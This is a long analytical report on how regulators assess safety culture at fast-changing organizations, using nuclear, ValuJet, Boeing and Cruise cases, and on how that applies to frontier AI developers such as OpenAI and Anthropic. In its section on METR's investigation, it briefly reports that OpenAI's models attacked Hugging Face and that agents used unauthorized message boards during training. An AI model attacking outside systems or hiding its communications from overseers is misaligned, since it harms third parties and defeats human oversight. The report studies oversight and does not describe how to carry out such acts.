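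It is hard to tell how much this oversight helped, because no plant in the same condition went without it. The 2009 order did not prevent a chilled environment at Watts Bar, partly because TVA did not follow it.

Scheduled culture surveys did not expose the problems in the three American cases either. The problems came to light when an engineer complained at Millstone, workers found a hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, and employees at Watts Bar went to the NRC and the inspector general. Faster surveys began only once people knew what to look for. These cases are therefore more useful for learning how to follow a known problem than how to find one.

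### Advantages that nuclear regulators had

The reactors at Millstone and Davis-Besse were already shut down while the assessors worked, so the main danger had receded. Each month of delay also cost the owners money, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. Millstone's Unit 3 was out of service for more than two years. To create the same conditions at an AI developer, a regulator would have to stop it from training or releasing models during the assessment. Otherwise, the regulator would have to judge the culture while the risky work continued, as the NRC did at Watts Bar.

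The NRC also had resident inspectors and detailed technical standards for them to inspect against. If managers at Watts Bar had said that safety came first while maintenance slipped, inspectors could have checked the valves. Britain's rule also depends on technical agreement. A company can list the posts that a reactor needs because people have run reactors for decades. Nobody has an equally settled list for a frontier AI developer, so a regulator would find it harder to say which cuts or mergers are dangerous.

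Each American case also concerned a single site, which made assessors easier to find. TVA staffed its review teams largely with people from its headquarters and its other nuclear plants, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah. They understood reactors but did not work for the managers at Watts Bar. A frontier AI developer may have no comparable second site to borrow assessors from, and many of the outsiders who best understand its work are employed by its competitors.

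## What happened when regulators judged other fast-growing or restructured companies?

Regulators in aviation and driverless cars have had to judge companies that changed faster than any nuclear site. ValuJet, an American budget airline, grew from two aircraft to 52 in two and a half years. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, won permission to expand in August 2023 and lost its permits that October. Its founders had left by the time investigators reported on its culture. Boeing is older and far larger, but was still reorganizing its safety work when an expert panel assessed it.

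Sometimes nobody examined the part of the company where the danger lay. In other cases somebody found the problem, but the regulator let the company carry on much as before until there was an accident.

### ValuJet

On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), describes what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies and inspects American airlines, knew about ValuJet before the crash.

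The airline began flying in October 1993. It had 22 aircraft at the end of 1994 and 48 a year later. Between its launch and the crash, its fleet doubled about every six and a half months on average, though from the end of 1994 it doubled closer to every 14 months. A senior vice president who joined in June 1994 found "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth", including maintenance records in poor shape. Early in 1995 he and the company's president agreed to add no more than 21 aircraft a year, but the fleet grew by about 26 that year.

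The FAA made 1,471 maintenance inspections of ValuJet before the crash, or nearly 50 a month. But on February 14, 1996, analysts at FAA headquarters pointed out that only six of the inspections in 1994 and 1995 had covered manuals and procedures, and none had covered the program for inspecting aircraft structures. They also counted 46 violations since 1993, with 20 still open. They recommended considering immediate recertification, which would have made ValuJet prove again that it was fit to operate as an airline.

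The Atlanta office that supervised ValuJet did not see this report until after the crash, though a headquarters employee had passed on the main concerns. The deputy director of the responsible FAA division testified that he had not known of the report either, but the manager whose staff wrote it said he had hand-delivered it to the deputy director.

The FAA's Atlanta office was independently reaching a similar view. It began an intensive inspection on February 22, and on February 29 three of its inspectors wrote to ValuJet's president that the airline did not appear to have a structure that could handle its growth and might have "an organizational culture that is in conflict with" the highest degree of safety. They also changed the conditions attached to ValuJet's certificate so that it needed the FAA's approval before adding aircraft or routes, as Lopez reported after the crash. Neither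 side disclosed the restriction at the time, and ValuJet told the public it was slowing down to smooth out some rough edges.

Ten weeks before the crash, the FAA made a finding about ValuJet's culture based on fresh evidence. It used the finding to halt the airline's growth but let the existing fleet keep flying. The NTSB thought the FAA's Atlanta office had responded properly but too late, because ValuJet had already outgrown its ability to oversee its own maintenance.

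### What the inspectors missed

The fire started with oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' masks and get very hot when activated. Mechanics at SabreTech, a Miami company that did heavy maintenance for ValuJet, had removed expired generators from three aircraft. SabreTech staff boxed them without safety caps or hazard labels and delivered them to ValuJet, which loaded them into the hold.

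The FAA's maintenance inspector for ValuJet tried to inspect SabreTech in January 1996, but he left after two or three hours to deal with another problem. The FAA inspected ValuJet 306 times between February 22 and May 1, but none of those inspections were at SabreTech or any other contractor doing heavy maintenance. After the crash, five inspectors spent five days at SabreTech. They found out-of-date manuals, parts without identifying tags and no formal training program for mechanics. This evidence was easy to get, but inspecting ValuJet itself more often would not have uncovered it.

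A staff survey would probably have missed it too, because none of the 587 people who recorded hours on the three aircraft worked for ValuJet. Three-quarters of them did not work for SabreTech either, since labor agencies had supplied them. Anyone who assesses a company that contracts out risky work has to decide whose safety culture to assess.

It is less clear whether recertification in February would have prevented the crash. The FAA's review that summer covered maintenance contracts. But the February recommendations, as the NTSB reproduces them, concern manuals, structural inspections, shops and the maintenance program, and don't mention contractors.

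### Why supervision fell behind

The head of the FAA's Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors. His superiors refused because their staffing model, which did not account for an airline's rapid growth, showed that the office had enough people and perhaps too many. By late 1995, ValuJet was putting about 40 pilots a month through training, and the FAA's principal operations inspector had one assistant, who spent nearly all his time testing those pilots. Growth added to the inspectors' routine work just when they needed time to look at the company as a whole.

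The same inspector testified that ValuJet had been meeting its requirements: "I had no right to step in and request that they be slowed." Yet the letter of February 29 relied on an existing regulation and new evidence. It cited four recent occurrences, including two aircraft that ran off runways and one that landed with an empty fuel tank. The inspectors had worried about the growth for months, but they restricted it only when they had incidents to cite.

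Figures from the first week of the special inspection also cast doubt on the records the FAA had been reading until then. ValuJet had 132 maintenance delays that week, compared with about 44 a week in January, and the number of repairs it postponed rose from 12 a day to 58. Aircraft don't deteriorate that fast, so it is more likely that staff began to record defects they had previously let pass. If so, the January records had made the airline's aircraft look in better condition than they were.

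Four days after the crash, the FAA's administrator, David Hinson, ordered another investigation. FlightGlobal reported that he also told a Senate committee "There is no grey area" when the FAA calls an airline safe, though his own inspectors had described one in February. ValuJet stopped flying on June 18 under an agreement with the FAA. It resumed on September 30 with a much smaller fleet, after retraining its pilots, revising its maintenance program and cutting the number of contractors.

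### What makes the FAA look harder at a growing airline?

An internal FAA task force responded to the ValuJet crash with 31 recommendations in September 1996, and its leaders expected most of them to take three to six months. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's 90-Day Safety Review* (1998), the FAA and its parent department had completed nine after eighteen months. They had not completed the recommendation to watch airlines more closely in their first five years. Its target date was October 1999, when ValuJet would already have been more than five years old.

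In the American system, the clearest trigger for closer review is an airline's age. According to Groff (2008), *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, the Department of Transportation judges an airline's finances and management, and limits what a new airline may do for five years. During that time, the airline must file a formal request to add aircraft, expand service or change routes. Afterwards, the department reviews it informally every three or four years, or sooner if it proposes a significant change to its service, fleet or management. An airline that wants a new kind of authority, such as permission to fly large aircraft, restarts the five-year period.

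The FAA's safety inspectors have had separate guidance since 1998 on monitoring airlines "During Periods of Growth or Major Change". It lists signs that a company's resources may no longer match its operations. Staff turnover and a management restructuring are early signs, and unpaid bills are a late one. According to Groff, no particular rate of growth triggers extra surveillance. The local manager and the principal inspector decide what the signs mean and whether to respond.

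That means the old problem can return. In December 2005 a seaplane belonging to Chalk's Ocean Airways lost a wing near Miami, and all 20 people aboard died. Chalk's was in financial difficulty rather than growing, but the same guidance applied. The NTSB found that the FAA had received cues from several sources but had not changed its surveillance. The Department of Transportation had also begun to doubt the airline's fitness, but its analyst put off a ruling, partly because Chalk's might soon have a new owner.

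A later audit by the department's inspector general, *FAA Oversight Is Not Keeping Pace With the Changes*, examined how the FAA identifies growth at regional airlines. The auditors judged the process ineffective in key areas and found that inspectors did not adjust their surveillance when an airline changed. Hampton (2018) told Congress that the FAA's main tool for assessing risk was subjective and did not quantify events such as rapid expansion or the loss of key staff. The FAA accepted all ten of the audit's recommendations, and its *Evaluation of a Certificate Holder’s Management of Significant Changes* (2020) updated the form that inspectors use for rapid growth or downsizing. More than twenty years after ValuJet, the agency was still working out how to recognize an airline that was growing too fast, even though an airline's aircraft are easy to count.

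### Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed a law in December 2020 ordering an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel first met more than two years later, on March 1, 2023, and reported within a year, on February 26, 2024.

FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel's report, describes the most thorough assessment of the three cases. Members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and analyzed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had run. In eleven weeks, they also held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with people ranging from assembly workers to a board member. However, confidentiality agreements kept members from using assistants, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

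Boeing had a safety management system that met international standards, a chief aerospace safety officer, and an online portal called Speak Up for reporting concerns, but the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else. Many employees could not explain the safety culture program. They doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their own manager, but the panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved those concerns. In some cases, a manager who set an employee's pay could end up investigating that employee's report.

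The FAA lets about 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. In 2021 Boeing moved the administration of this group out of the business units to protect the group's independence. The panel thought the new structure was better, but it found that some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures also still described the old arrangement. Two years or more after the change, an assessor who relied on the organization chart would have been wrong about who supervised some of the engineers.

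Boeing had once led the industry in human factors, the study of how people such as pilots work with machines. According to the panel, years of earlier reorganization, decentralization and downsizing, along with a headquarters move, had eroded that expertise. Experienced engineers had also left or retired during the pandemic.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* noted that an expert review of the company was already under way. The experts had been working for ten months and had not yet reported. Even a much quicker report might not have helped, because Boeing workers left out the bolts that held the panel in September 2023, six months into the review, and the experts were not inspecting assembly work. They did hear about weaknesses that let such errors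 through, including employees being unsure where to report a problem. The accident therefore does not clearly show that the experts missed something. They had already learned much of what they would report, but it could not influence anyone until they published it.

The FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day and soon capped 737 MAX production. It responded more slowly to the culture findings. FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 recommendations in September, six months after the panel had made them. In 2025 the FAA gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to act on the agency's behalf, let it resume certifying some of its own aircraft, and raised the production cap from 38 a month to 42. The agency cited its inspectors' reviews of the production lines as grounds for the higher cap. By late 2026 the panel's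 interviews were around three years old and Boeing had a different chief executive, so the interviews are now better evidence of what to check at Boeing than of what its employees think.

### Cruise

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. A week later one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its fleet.

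On October 2 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. When Cruise met regulators the next day, it tried to show them the full video. According to Dan Luu's notes on the later investigation, internet trouble prevented this in three meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, eleven weeks after the vote to let it expand.

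Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*), and published its report on January 25, 2024. The firm concluded that leaders had fixated on correcting media stories that blamed Cruise for the initial collision, but it did not find that anyone had meant to deceive. It also blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "'us versus them' mentality with regulators" (NPR, 2024, *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*).

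That last conclusion calls for caution because Cruise paid for the law firm's report, according to *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that it had filed a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation. The law firm's criticisms of the leadership are easier to trust because they went against its client's interest, although most of those leaders had gone by then. CBT News reported that the co-founders and nine other leaders had resigned or lost their jobs, and that Cruise had laid off 24 percent of its workforce.

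So less than four months after the events, the culture finding described a management team that no longer existed. It may still have applied to the people who remained, some of whom had sat silently in those meetings, but the investigators had not tested whether habits changed under new leaders. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so this can no longer be tested.

This was a missed finding. Nothing in the accounts of the investigation suggests that either regulator had assessed Cruise's culture before the August vote. The objections they heard were about how the cars behaved, and they didn't learn whether the company would volunteer bad news until it had some to report.

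### Comparing the cases

| | ValuJet | Boeing | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | Fleet doubled every 6 to 7 months on average | Repeated changes to its safety organization from 2019 on | Expansion, suspension, and loss of its leaders and a quarter of its staff in under six months |
| Age of the evidence | One day when the FAA restricted growth | Up to a year at publication | Nearly four months at publication |
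| Who could act | The FAA | The FAA; the panel could only recommend | Two California regulators |
| How fast they acted | A week from the start of the special inspection to the limit on growth; 38 days from the crash to the grounding | One day after the door panel blew out; six months after the culture report | 22 days after the collision |

The FAA's limit on ValuJet's growth is the only decision here where a judgment about culture changed what a company could do before the accident. That judgment was also the least thorough, since inspectors based it on a week of new inspections and a few incidents. Boeing's panel spent a year and reached much better supported conclusions, but they changed nothing in the meantime.

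The ValuJet inspectors could move quickly because they already knew the airline and could change the conditions of its certificate themselves. The experts who reviewed Boeing had to learn about the company first and then give their recommendations to someone else. At Cruise, the investigators reported to the company, and regulators had suspended its permits three months before the investigators' report came out.

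Every full stop, however, followed an injury or a mechanical failure that nobody could dispute. Officials who ground an airline must be able to defend the decision if it is challenged, which is easier with a wreck as evidence than with a set of interviews. The ValuJet inspectors chose a milder measure that they could justify on weaker evidence. If they had taken it in early 1995, when the airline had 22 aircraft and its own managers already thought it was growing too quickly, ValuJet would have had fewer aircraft to maintain and less need for contractors like SabreTech.

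## What have outsiders learned about culture inside AI developers, and how soon was it out of date?

The experts who reviewed Boeing and the inspectors who doubted ValuJet could enter the companies and question staff. No outsider appears to have published a comparable assessment of safety culture at a frontier AI developer, let alone one that combines a staff survey, interviews with randomly chosen employees, and observation. The public evidence comes from the companies' own policies, a short investigation inside OpenAI on a different subject, and employees who speak up, most of whom have left.

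### Ratings based on published documents

Ratings often start with companies' safety policies because anyone can read them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks in which twelve AI companies describe how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave a score, quoted the text behind it, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

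Risk culture is one part of the study's governance dimension, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. As with the other parts, its score depends on the published text. A framework's promise that employees can report concerns anonymously counts even if no one has dared to use the channel. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, and that they assess whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is.

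Such a score therefore measures what a company is willing to promise in public, which is worth knowing but is not its culture or climate. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The threat of a fine makes a promise more expensive to break, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. Most of the frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Precise promises can also fail, as they did at the Tennessee Valley Authority, where procedures against retaliation went unused.

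Text can also change much faster than habits. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. In governance, it would score 75 percent, against a median of 20. A policy team could probably draft much of that improvement in a few weeks, while the people who train the models might work just as before. Some companies had also weakened their commitments from one version to the next without a change log or a clear justification, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the company had come to care less or had found a rule unworkable.

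These ratings are more useful as a guide to how companies are organized. Only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. An assessor could use these findings to decide whom to interview, or to ask a company why nobody holds such a role.

The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, is broader. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains, many of them about practices outside the frameworks. The institute also surveys the companies, but each company gives one official response, which a single person in its policy department could complete. A safety climate survey at a nuclear plant goes to everyone on site, because the maintenance crew may disagree with the policy department.

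### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers got further inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

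OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, at the end of July. In its first report, the team raised questions about how the company had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again on August 15 and 16 and supplied a fuller set. METR published the results on August 26.

A nuclear plant's culture assessors also spend about a week on site, but there are ten of them, and they use the time to interview and observe people. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work to analyze, each extremely long.

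The investigation covered the models' behavior. Greenblatt's (2026) summary lists what the agreement with OpenAI left out: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI investigated the incident, and what it planned to fix. Someone assessing culture would start with several of these. For example, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. An assessor would ask whether any employee noticed, whether they told a manager, and what the manager did about it, but the investigators had no mandate to answer these questions.

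The agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. OpenAI cut some figures and limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in METR's private version. In return, METR could open the report by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. METR said OpenAI had not, except where the report noted otherwise. This arrangement is sensible because readers at least learn whether something important is missing.

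METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It says these considerations affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An assessor of culture would feel this pressure more strongly, because whether managers "discourage" or "punish" dissent is largely a matter of wording, whereas transcripts are the same whoever reads them. Even in METR's case, OpenAI's feedback led to changes of emphasis and tone.

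The visit produced a little indirect evidence in favor of OpenAI's culture. The company handed over more data each time the investigators complained, and METR found the staff forthcoming during an unusually busy period. But OpenAI had made these employees available for the purpose, whereas NRC assessors draw names at random so that a plant can't choose its most cooperative people.

METR published about six weeks after the events it studied, which was quick compared with the Boeing review. Even so, Johannes Heidecke's departure as head of safety systems became public in those weeks. METR's first visit also came at about the time OpenAI closed or reorganized its Preparedness team (accounts differ on which). The investigators could have asked about this while they were there, but it wasn't part of their job.

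### Who decides what outsiders may publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later. But two people familiar with talks about outside evaluation told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The talks also covered having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once.

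Both companies qualified this. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Firms new to its models, however, must let Anthropic review and approve their reports until they know the models better. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve entire reports, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts.

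The negotiations moved so fast that the reporting was soon out of date. Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, but the Reuters article did not appear until October 13. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access close to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

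These talks were about evaluating models and their risks, but similar terms would do more damage to a study of culture. An employee who sits in to protect trade secrets, even a discreet one, could make people as reluctant to speak as would the supervisors whom NRC assessors keep out of focus groups. An assessor allowed to work at only one developer at a time would find it harder to learn what is normal in the industry. Much of the value of INPO's evaluators presumably comes from having seen many plants.

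Redaction can also leave readers with only the assessor's verdict. A culture finding usually rests on examples, such as a meeting where someone asked for a delay and a director refused, and the company may cut an example that involves an unreleased model. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, argues in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, and that AI companies don't yet make the kind of standardized claims about risk that an auditor could verify. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the point applies at least as well to culture. Readers who can't see what a verdict was based on also can't tell when that basis no longer exists.

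### What employees say

The frankest accounts of culture come from people who have quit. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained about its "safety culture and processes" (Fortune, 2024). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" at the company. Miles Brundage, who resigned two months later, cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons.

In June 2024, current and former staff of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They asked the companies to support a culture of open criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it considers rigorous debate crucial and already has an anonymous "integrity hotline". Boeing also had a reporting channel, but the expert panel found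 that many employees doubted it was anonymous. OpenAI's reply does not show whether its staff trust the hotline, and an assessor could learn that only from the staff.

It is hard to know whose views this kind of testimony represents. Suppose five of a developer's 400 research and safety staff criticize it in public. Outsiders can't tell whether 20 people share that view and one in four of them has spoken out, or 200 share it and one in 40 has.

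People who leave are probably unhappier than those who stay, and some, like Leike, go to a competitor. People who stay may keep quiet because they own shares or need the job. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A former employee's account can also be out of date when it is published, because their direct knowledge ends on their last day at work. Kokotajlo estimated how many safety researchers were left four months after his own departure.

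These accounts are still worth taking seriously, because employees' complaints at Millstone and Watts Bar revealed problems that the scheduled surveys had missed. An assessor can use them much more reliably to decide where to look than to judge how widespread a problem is. They are more credible when people make the same specific complaint separately, as Kokotajlo and Brundage seem to have done about publishing, though former colleagues who read each other's interviews are not fully independent witnesses.

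### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said the same day that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

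Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. On October 8 the three published a four-page letter denying wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected the fired employees' individual accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had been given that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department had not finished doing so. According to Koch (2026), in *The White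 House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. That piece is a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers and so have a stake in the argument.

OpenAI disputed this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations of its information-handling rules, but it has not disclosed the details.

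The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence but be unable to publish it without exposing the same confidential information again. Any company has to be able to punish leaks, and one that couldn't would have more reason to keep evaluators out. Both sides could be telling the truth about Korbak, since he may have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have sent something through a channel that OpenAI had not approved.

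The dismissals could make OpenAI's employees less willing to talk to an assessor, even if the company never meant to retaliate against anyone. OpenAI has not said publicly which messages or documents it considered violations. Unless it has been clearer internally, an employee invited to talk to an assessor can't tell what is safe to discuss. The three former employees wrote that current employees are now "afraid to speak". They were describing former colleagues, and nobody has published a measurement, but the claim is plausible.

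Fear could also make survey results look better as the safety climate gets worse. In a team of 40, for example, 30 people might rate the climate at 4 out of 5 and ten might rate it at 2, for an average of 3.5. If five of the ten become frightened and don't respond, the average rises to 3.7. If those five instead answer 4 to protect themselves, it rises to 3.75. Assessors could watch for a falling response rate, but that would reveal only the people who stayed silent, not those who raised their ratings.

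Five weeks before the Journal's report, METR had praised OpenAI's openness and called the investigation a strong precedent. That description was fair in August, but by October it was no longer a reliable guide to how freely OpenAI's staff would talk to an auditor. The three researchers worried that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

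### How quickly a description of OpenAI expired

Stelling and colleagues published their study in December 2025, long enough ago for it to have gone out of date, but it mostly concerns posts and procedures. If Anthropic appoints a different risk officer, the finding that its framework describes such an officer remains true until the company rewrites the framework. A description of teams and people is more likely to go out of date.

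The table lists statements an assessor could have made about OpenAI's organization on December 31, 2025. Judging by press reports on its reorganizations, all of them were true that day. The table also shows whether they still held at the end of March, June and September 2026.

| Statement on December 31, 2025 | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a Mission Alignment team | No | No | No |
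| Nobody holds the post of head of Preparedness | Probably not | No | Unclear |
| Johannes Heidecke leads safety systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sandhini Agarwal works at OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| No vice president is in charge of both research and safety | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sam Altman is chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greg Brockman is president | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist | Yes | Yes | Yes |

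Five of the eight statements concern the safety organization. Two of those were probably out of date by the end of March, and the other three went out of date in July. After nine months, well under half the interval between assessments at an American nuclear plant, only the statements about the three most senior people were certainly still true.

The description went out of date abruptly. In late June it was still as accurate as it had been in March, and someone who rechecked it then might reasonably have relied on it for another quarter. Within weeks it was wrong about who led safety systems and whom the safety teams reported to.

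An outdated statement can also become true again, as may have happened with the vacancy at Preparedness. OpenAI filled the post in early 2026. In August, when it denied having disbanded the team, it described specialist leaders who reported directly to the head of safety, which may mean the separate post no longer exists. The table omits the more basic statement that OpenAI has a Preparedness team, because nobody outside the company can say whether it was true to begin with.

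The table exaggerates how quickly things change because it draws on news reports, which rarely cover teams that stay the same. A full list of OpenAI's safety staff and procedures might have stayed accurate for considerably longer. The result also applies only to OpenAI, in a year when it was preparing to go public.

### Judgments about culture are harder to date

It is at least easy to see when facts about a developer's structure are out of date. Anyone who tried to arrange an interview with the Mission Alignment team in March would have learned that it no longer existed. Nothing comparable shows when a judgment about culture is out of date, and such a judgment may also last longer.

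Leike's complaint, for example, was 29 months old by October 2026. OpenAI had dissolved the team he led, and at least two people had since run safety systems. Yet Balesni made much the same complaint, writing that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The culture Leike described may have outlasted the structure around it, which would fit the finding that listed companies' cultures change slowly even when their chief executives leave. But a large company may have a few disappointed people who say this at any time, and both men had just left after a conflict with management. OpenAI's conduct toward METR in August is also evidence against that culture having lasted, because a company that always put its image first would be unlikely to have invited outsiders to write about one of its worst incidents, even with a right to redact.

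Stelling and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that AI companies kept a great deal of discretion at important decision points, and that independent oversight was largely absent. Ten months later, Anthropic had several outside evaluators at work, so the conclusion about oversight would have misled a reader who took it as a description of current practice. The conclusion about discretion seems to have held up better, since the companies still chose their own evaluators and were still bargaining with them over publication.

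Such judgments last partly because little could prove them wrong. "Safety comes second to products" doesn't specify any event that would make it false, so people can repeat it for years after they have stopped checking. It would be easier to tell when a narrower claim had gone out of date. If someone in 2024 had counted how many of OpenAI's launches went ahead before the safety tests were finished, an assessor could have repeated the count in 2026 and compared the two.

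## Could faster or event-triggered assessment keep pace?

People can keep repeating a judgment like "safety comes second to products" after the evidence for it is out of date, because nobody has to say how old the evidence is. Suppose assessors start a new round every T months and deliver each report L months after the fieldwork. The findings are L months old when the report arrives and L + T months old when the next one replaces it, so their average age while in use is L + T/2 months.

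If a company grows at a steady monthly rate g, then at least 1 - e^(-g × age) of its current employees joined after the fieldwork. With g at 0.082, Anthropic's recent rate, this gives:

| Interval between rounds | Time to report | Average age | Newcomers at average age | Greatest age | Newcomers at greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 months | 24 months | 86% | 42 months | 97% |
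| 2 years | 1 month | 13 months | 66% | 25 months | 87% |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10 months | 56% | 16 months | 73% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 19% | 4 months | 28% |
| 1 month | 1 week | 0.7 months | 6% | 1.2 months | 10% |

The shares in the table are calculated as if people used a finding equally often throughout the cycle and nobody left. Some people do leave, so the real shares would be higher. The shares are not error rates, because a culture can stay the same while the workforce changes.

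Cutting a month from the reporting time lowers the average age of the findings by a month, twice as much as cutting a month from the interval between rounds. With yearly rounds and four-month reports, a regulator could lower the average age from ten months to seven by finishing each report in one month. To get the same reduction by assessing more often, it would need twice as many rounds.

Matching a nuclear plant would be much harder. If a plant replaces a tenth of its staff each year and follows the two-year cycle, about 11 percent of its employees are newcomers when a finding is of average age. To keep the same share at Anthropic's growth rate, the average age of findings would have to be 1.4 months. Even if each report took only a month, assessors would have to start rounds a little over three weeks apart, before they had finished writing up the previous one.

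A quarterly cycle would keep up with hiring reasonably well but would still have trouble keeping up with reorganizations. Going by press reports from May 2024 to August 2026, more than half of all ten-week periods at OpenAI included a change to its safety teams or their leaders. The possible remedies (short surveys, routine records, triggers and embedded evaluators) don't all help with both hiring and reorganizations.

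### Short, frequent surveys

A short survey is the way to get newer evidence with the least effort. If everyone at a company of 5,300 people spent five minutes a month answering ten questions, it would take about 440 working hours a month. Software can separate the answers by team within a day, so reporting adds almost no delay.

The advice to run frequent surveys comes mainly from the chemical-company study. Its lead researcher, Mindy Bergman, said that a survey has "basically no predictive power" after four months, according to Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*. The four-month limit is poorly supported, and nobody has yet shown that a monthly survey predicts incidents better than a yearly one.

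In small teams, the bigger difficulty is noise. Take a safety team of 40 whose answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, and suppose that a random n of them respond to each survey. The average can then move between two surveys just because different people answered. At the usual 95 percent level, a change has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 0.8 × √((1 - n/40)/n) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

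| Respondents out of 40 | Smallest change that stands out from chance |
|---|---|
| 28 (70 percent) | 0.23 |
| 16 (40 percent) | 0.43 |
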